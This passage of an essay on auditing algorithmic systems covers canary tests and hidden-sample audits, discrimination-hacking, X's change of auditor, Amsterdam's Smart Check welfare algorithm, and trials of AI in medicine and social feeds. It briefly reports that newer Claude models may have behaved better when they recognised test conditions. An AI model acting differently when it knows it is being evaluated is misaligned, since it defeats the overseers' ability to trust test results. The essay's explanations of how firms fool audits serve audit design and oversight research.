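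A second source of answers helps. The auditor could submit some applications through an ordinary customer's account, note the results, and include the same applications in the official test. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the firm changes the answer to even one canary, the auditor catches it. The probability is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where the firm changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and q is the probability that the firm fails to recognise a canary. With two changes in 400 answers, 50 canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the firm only 18% of the time.

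To improve the odds, Godinot and colleagues hide which questions count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of records.
2. The company records its system's answer for every one, and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change.
3. The auditor looks up the answers for a random sample, using an encryption technique called private information retrieval. The company cannot tell which answers the auditor has read.

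The company therefore has to make the whole set look fair. The researchers simulated a company that wanted to hide half the racial gap in a model trained on the COMPAS data. In an ordinary audit, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers. With hidden questions, they had it change 156 of 2,778, and the chance of catching it with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%.

Part of that improvement comes from assuming the company is cautious. Changing 156 answers removes the entire gap, so almost any sample would pass. By the same formulas, a company that removed only half the gap would need to change about 78 answers. It would face the same 68% risk of detection as in an ordinary audit and have roughly an even chance of passing. With hidden questions, a dishonest company must therefore choose between a higher risk of failing and a higher risk of being caught.

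The method is fast. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a small database and less than four seconds in an eight-gigabyte one. But it works poorly for small groups. In a test on hate-speech data, where the gap was tiny and the smallest language group made up 8% of the records, the method caught the company 2.8% of the time with 50 canaries.

An auditor can also use prior knowledge of what the right answers should look like, and become suspicious if a company's answers differ too much from them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails if the knowledge comes from a public dataset, because the company can use the same dataset to prepare convincing answers. In hiring, an auditor would struggle to find such knowledge that is private, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

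A company might also use a fair model during the audit and replace it the next day. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) tries to choose questions so that any model giving the same answers would have nearly the same gap between groups. An estimate of the gap is then considered manipulation-proof. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the method had been demonstrated only on linear models and small datasets. A large language model is far more flexible, so it could probably match the audited answers and still treat other applicants differently.

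Some models may behave better when they recognise a test, even without any instruction from the company. Newer versions of Claude may have done this in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. If a model does this, even an honest company will get a misleadingly good result. Hiding which questions count won't prevent this, because the model may recognise all of them as test questions.

### Discrimination-hacking

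In the social sciences, "p-hacking" means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a similar practice in fairness testing, called discrimination-hacking. A company tries many models or samples and reports a combination with a small gap between groups, although the gap will be larger once the model is in use.

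A company that can test several samples and publish only one result can often pass a bias test by luck. Suppose a hiring tool would fail the four-fifths rule on 80% of the samples its maker could choose. If the maker tries ten independent samples, there is an 89% chance that the tool passes on at least one, and the maker can publish that result.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The last column shows the results for the split on which logistic regression did best.

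| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

On average, logistic regression had about twice the gap of the other three. A lender that showed a regulator only the chosen division could present logistic regression as the fairest of the four. A careless lender that tested only once could reach the same false conclusion in good faith.

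The result also depends on where a company tests. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression on one urban county, the gap was 8.69%, but the same model had a gap of 30.63% in a more rural area near Boston. A vendor that sells across the country could choose to test where its product does well.

Companies can also choose what to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes leaving out the characteristics or measures that produce bad results. A vendor could publish figures for sex but not for race, or report equal precision but omit unequal false positive rates. It could also choose a cut-off that makes its results look better. New York's bias audit rules leave room for such choices, partly because they allow test data. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which audit providers worried that vague rules would let bad actors cherry-pick.

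A company can legitimately search through many models for a fairer one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that comparable models often differed by about 20% in disparate impact but by less than 5% in accuracy, so a company can often find a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. It should then test the chosen model on data it did not use to make the choice, to find out whether the model is fairer or only scored well by chance.

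Black and colleagues recommend that companies repeat fairness tests on several splits of the data, report margins of error, record every analysis they try, and register their test plan beforehand. They also note that American courts often expect people who allege discrimination to show that a gap between groups is not due to chance, and they want companies that claim to be fair to face similar scrutiny.

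### How X changed its auditor

A company allowed to choose its auditor can avoid a critical one. After FTI Consulting criticised X's assessment of systemic risks in 2024, X refused to make the recommended changes. According to Albert, X argued that the European Commission was already investigating, that the scope of the rules was uncertain, and that the Commission might eventually contradict FTI.

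X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) records that the company repaired a faulty contact page within weeks and planned to add information about moderation to its help pages. X refused a recommendation to enforce its rules more consistently for accounts with paid checkmarks or large followings, replying that context matters and that paying users are subject to the same rules. X was apparently willing to make small repairs but not to accept criticism of how it ran the platform.

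X's argument about uncertainty has some merit, because a company could spend money on a change that the Commission later finds unnecessary or inadequate. But X could still have done the missing risk assessments, which the law requires anyway.

X hired BDO for the next audit. Of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Unlike FTI, BDO belonged to the industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold many conclusions while the Commission is investigating.

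BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows that advice. BDO did not test ten provisions under investigation, including those on systemic risk, because it lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons and criteria for the proceedings. BDO wrote that its negative overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

BDO adopted its report on 1 September 2025, according to X (2025). Three months later the Commission fined X for three breaches, all under provisions that BDO had not tested. One breach concerned the advert archive, and BDO would not have needed the Commission's files to check whether people could search it.

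Albert suspects that X changed auditors because it wanted one it could expect to withhold conclusions. The timing is consistent with this, but X could also have had ordinary commercial reasons. X did not need to pressure BDO, because other firms in the coalition had withheld conclusions for clients that never changed auditors. Under these rules, a company can get a less critical audit just by hiring a firm whose habits it already knows.

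### What the remedies cost

Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors depend on the companies they examine. They name rotating auditors, state-funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives.

Requiring companies to change auditors regularly would limit how close an auditor and a client can become. The Digital Services Act allows a relationship of up to ten years, while some other EU audit rules require such changes. But changing auditors can also remove a critic, as it did at X, and a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. A fixed three-year term that the company could not end without the regulator's consent would better protect auditors who criticize the company, although it could also keep a poor auditor in place.

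If the regulator appointed the auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please the company. Platforms could still pay for audits through a levy. The regulator would need staff to select and supervise auditors, and it would have few firms to choose from, since three accountancy firms carried out most of the first audits. A platform under investigation would also object that its investigator had picked its auditor. Appointment seems worthwhile despite these problems for the largest platforms, where a weak audit affects millions of people, but it would be harder to justify for every small vendor of hiring software.

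An appointed auditor could still withhold opinions on matters under investigation. The Commission could end that practice much more easily by banning it.

Unannounced tests are the best defence against answers that a company gives only to auditors. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts sees what customers see, provided the company does not recognise the accounts. The Japanese regulators' searches show how easily a company can recognise them. The auditor therefore needs many accounts that behave differently, as well as legal protection from terms of service that ban such testing. In tests of hiring tools, invented applications also take up recruiters' time and may displace real applicants if places are limited. Auditors still need announced visits, because they cannot read a company's risk files in secret.

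Whether to publish the test protocol is a difficult choice. A company that knows every detail can prepare for the test instead of improving its product. But if the protocol is secret, the company doesn't know what standard to meet, and outsiders can't check whether the auditor treated the company fairly. A secret test can also become less useful over time. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test lending models on confidential data, but note that developers have tuned models even to hidden test sets. The regulator would have to keep replacing the data, which costs money and makes results from different years harder to compare.

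Regulators can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the measure, the cut-off and the pass mark, and keeping only the sample secret. Burnat and Davidson's repair makes a published measure safer, and the method of Godinot and colleagues hides the sample. Neither ensures that the records in the sample resemble those of the people the system is used on, so the auditor should have the final say over which records go into it.

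A simpler option for the hospital's tool is a law requiring the software firm to log each decision when the tool makes it, in a form that nobody can alter later. An auditor could then draw a random sample from last year's log. The tool would have made those decisions before the firm knew which ones the auditor would examine, so the firm could no longer pass by changing two answers. The hospital would have to pay for secure storage and protect its applicants' privacy.

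## Whether good test results predict good consequences

Test results describe a system's output, and people feel the consequences only after somebody acts on it. A tamper-proof log would show an auditor every decision the hospital's hiring tool made last year, but not whether the hospital ended up with better nurses or whether rejected applicants found other work.

### From a score to an outcome

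A system's score affects people through a series of steps, and each step can go wrong. A person or a rule turns the score into a decision, such as flagging an application. The organisation then acts on the decision, for example by opening an investigation, and the action affects somebody's life.

An accurate AI system may not improve its users' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors who use AI. In one, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression.

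Doctors can also trust a system too much. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall in ordinary practice.

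A system's decisions don't lead to action when staff stop responding to them. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, before anybody had evaluated it independently. Outside evaluators later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. It produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, and Liu and colleagues point out that so many alerts could tire staff and undermine any benefit from the correct ones.

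Even acting promptly on a prediction may not help. Wisconsin's schools used a system to predict which pupils would drop out, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. Georgia State University's advising programme, by contrast, raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in its six-year trial. Both used data to find students who needed help, so the difference may come from the help those students received.

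### The same errors in two cities

Suppose two cities use the same tool to screen 1,000 welfare applications each. In each city the tool flags 150 applications, and 90 of those flags are wrong. Precision is 40% in both cities, and every other accuracy measure is identical.

The first city phones the people it has flagged. If each call takes 20 minutes, the 90 mistakes lead to 30 hours of unnecessary calls. The second city stops payment for eight weeks while it investigates, so with the same 90 mistakes, innocent households lose a total of 90 × 8 = 720 weeks of income.

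The second city would save more household-weeks by shortening the stoppage than by buying a better model. Cutting the stoppage from eight weeks to two would save 540, even with the old model. A model with 60 wrong flags instead of 90 would save 240 if the stoppage stayed at eight weeks. An auditor who examined only the software would probably recommend the better model.

Some mistakes are useful. Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy*, a case study from Northeastern University, describes software that finds news articles for Pregnancy Justice, an American organisation that tracks criminal charges related to pregnancy. About two in five of the articles it sent each week were irrelevant. To fix this, the developers retrained the model on articles that the organisation's staff had labelled, which cut the false positive rate from 55% to about 10%. Larger language models did little better or worse,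 and one took 353 times as long to run.

The developers then proposed a stricter cut-off, which would remove more irrelevant articles but also lose some relevant ones. The staff replied that they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policies and other criminal cases helped them understand the context in which prosecutors bring these charges. The developers had measured the errors properly but had assumed that every error made the results less useful.

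This case study covers one organisation and comes from the people who built its software. They did not measure whether the extra articles improved the organisation's legal work. The case study also gives the original false positive rate as near 40% in one place and 55% in another. But nobody could have used a more accurate figure to learn what the staff wanted.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

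Wrong flags did much more harm in Amsterdam. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. According to one internal forecast, the system would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

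The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on the confidential data. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions can be traced to particular inputs. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

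A flagged application could be rejected only after review by three employees, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which poorly represented the applications it would screen, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

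### The first bias and its repair

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it tested for bias by comparing the share of each group's applicants that the model had wrongly flagged.

The original model failed this test. Lighthouse Reports gives the share wrongly flagged as 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, a rate about 30% higher for foreigners. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. By another measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. Among those it flagged, 40% of the Dutch applicants and 33% of the others had done nothing that needed investigating.

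The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce software. The caseworkers were also biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to cases that deserved investigation if the person had a Western nationality, and less if the person did not. They did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the association between a foreign background and errors in the training data, and the retrained model's wrongful flags fell almost equally on Western and non-Western applicants. But the repair also widened the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong, and it increased the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents.

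In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer and the accountancy firm Deloitte approved the project. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

The Participation Council, a panel of residents and interest groups that included people on welfare, disagreed. According to *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, the designers removed variables such as age on the council's advice, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. Its objection, which could not have been resolved by a bias test, was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that searching everybody's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

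### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. The biases reversed.

| | Nationality that suffered more wrongful flags | Sex that suffered more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test without consequences | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Retrained model, same test | Neither, or almost | Men |
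| Retrained model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The cut-off was probably too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained mostly on suspicious cases, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain than the increase in investigations.

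The difference may partly have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, a difference of 22%. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With groups of this size, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants.

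The city gives a more favourable account of the model on Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case on effectiveness because it published the totals behind its analysis, although the city calculated those totals and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. On bias, the city's description of the results as inconclusive may be fairer.

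A better pilot could have settled much of this. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center's article says a human also reviewed each application. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison between the model and caseworkers has to use applications from a different period, when the applicants may have been different.

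### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the project, had recommended ending it earlier that month. He argued that the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but the city council backed the alderman the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

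The city's decision to stop using the model was reasonable because the model had shown no clear benefit in practice. But no screening process can offer certainty, and the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Applicants gained only if the caseworkers' bias did less harm than the model's, which nobody had established.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to councillors drafted in 2024, proposes adding random checks to the investigations that staff start because something looks suspicious. This design is sound because ordinary investigations reveal errors only among people already under suspicion. Random checks also reveal errors among everyone else, so the city could learn whether suspicion falls on the groups that make the most mistakes.

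Neither the tests nor the pilot measured the outcomes in the original forecast. A few months is too short to learn whether 125 fewer people a year end up in debt collection.

### Following women after a mammogram

Researchers have followed the chain much further in breast screening, where they usually begin with accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. It would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% instead of 5.5%. This kind of comparison cannot show how radiologists would use the AI's advice.

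*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The trial therefore tested radiologists and software together. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

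| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and a doctor diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is much closer to what women care about than the detection rate, because these cancers had time to grow unnoticed. The AI group had about 82 and the other group about 93, or 12% fewer in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

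The trial aimed only to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it narrowly succeeded. It is good evidence that clinics using AI can nearly halve the reading work without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity looks like stronger evidence, but sensitivity depends on two counts:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

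Screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 264 in the other group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 340 / 433, or 78.5%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

The next screening round would probably have found some of those extra cancers at a later stage, so finding them sooner may have saved lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Some results are encouraging, such as 75 invasive interval cancers with AI against 89 without, but the trial did not formally test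 these differences.

### Changing what people see on X

The audits of ranking systems described earlier measured what appeared in people's feeds, but could not show whether it changed anybody's mind. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

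In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some people's feeds for a week.

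The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after each experiment.

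| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in warmth, survey after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Change in warmth, questions inside the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Change in anger, questions inside the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts in the later survey to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings toward the other party. The comparison makes a two-point change sound large, and both intervals for that survey come close to zero. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Most participants noticed no change in their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers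 wanted.

The experiment did not significantly change how often people visited the platform, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and shared posts. A company that watched only these usual measures would have missed the difference between the two feeds.

The result also shows why exposure alone does not reliably predict consequences. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which changes much of what people see, and found no effect on polarisation. The narrower change in this study had an effect, apparently because it targeted the posts that affect polarisation. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers did not ask about the other party again months later. They also did not measure behaviour such as voting.

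### Designs for measuring both together

An assessment of both technical performance and consequences has to record the system's errors, what people did about them and what happened next. It also needs a rough estimate of what would have happened without the system.

| Design | Cost | Speed | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets the system | High if researchers must follow people for years, modest for a quick change to software | Days to years | That the system caused the average difference, in that setting |
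| Staged rollout: every site gets the system, at different times | Moderate, since the organisation planned to introduce it anyway | Months to years | A causal effect, if the order is random and the analysis allows for changes over time |
| Pilot with a comparison group: similar people or offices carry on without it | Low to moderate | Weeks to months | A difference, which may come from the groups rather than the system |
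| Monitoring after release: the organisation records outcomes as it works | Low per case, but it never ends | Fast for common failures, slow for rare ones | That something is going wrong, but seldom why |

How long a trial takes depends on how long its outcome takes to appear. The experiment on X took ten days for each participant, while the Swedish trial's main result came out almost five years after the first woman joined.

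A staged rollout suits organisations that are unwilling to leave anyone without the new system. Sánchez describes a staged rollout at four American stroke centres, which started using software that detects blocked arteries at different times. With the software, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The study included only 243 treated patients, which was enough to detect faster treatment but too few to determine whether patients recovered better.

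Amsterdam could have turned its pilot into a small trial by assigning applications at random to Smart Check or to caseworkers. Investigators could then have assessed the flagged applications without knowing which process had flagged them. The city could also have checked a random sample of the unflagged ones and recorded how long each applicant waited for money. With 1,600 applications, the result on bias would still have been uncertain, but the city would have had a fair comparison of the two processes. The hospital could run a similar trial by deciding at random, for each vacancy, whether recruiters see the tool's scores. A year later, it could compare how many of the nurses hired with and without the scores were still in their jobs.

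Monitoring is the weakest design for establishing causes, but it can reveal effects that develop only after people get used to a system. In four Polish clinics, experienced doctors had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study only compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, no test of the software before release could have shown it.

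### Consequences that are too slow or too diffuse

Many of the consequences that matter most are too rare, or take too long to appear, for any of the four designs to measure. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it, eleven times as many as the Swedish trial had. And by the time researchers know whether a screening system has reduced deaths, the clinics will probably have replaced it.

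Diffuse effects are even harder to measure. Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds of only some of their 1,256 participants, and nothing changed for other X users. If X pushed down hostile posts for everyone, politicians and commentators might write fewer of them, and the effect could be much larger. They might also find new ways to provoke people that the language model doesn't detect. An experiment on individuals can't measure either response. Researchers would have to change the feed for whole countries and compare them, and there are too few similar countries for that to work well.

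Researchers usually compromise by measuring an earlier outcome that predicts the later one, as the Swedish trial did with interval cancers. This works only where other research has established the link between the two, and there is far more of that research in medicine than in social media or welfare. Sánchez also points out that trials are usually large enough to detect the hoped-for benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so finding no harm is only weak evidence that there is none.

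The objection is a good reason not to demand proof of a system's effects on elections or death rates before anyone may use it, but a much weaker reason not to measure consequences that appear quickly. If the second invented city kept a record, it would know within eight weeks how many households had lost their income by mistake.
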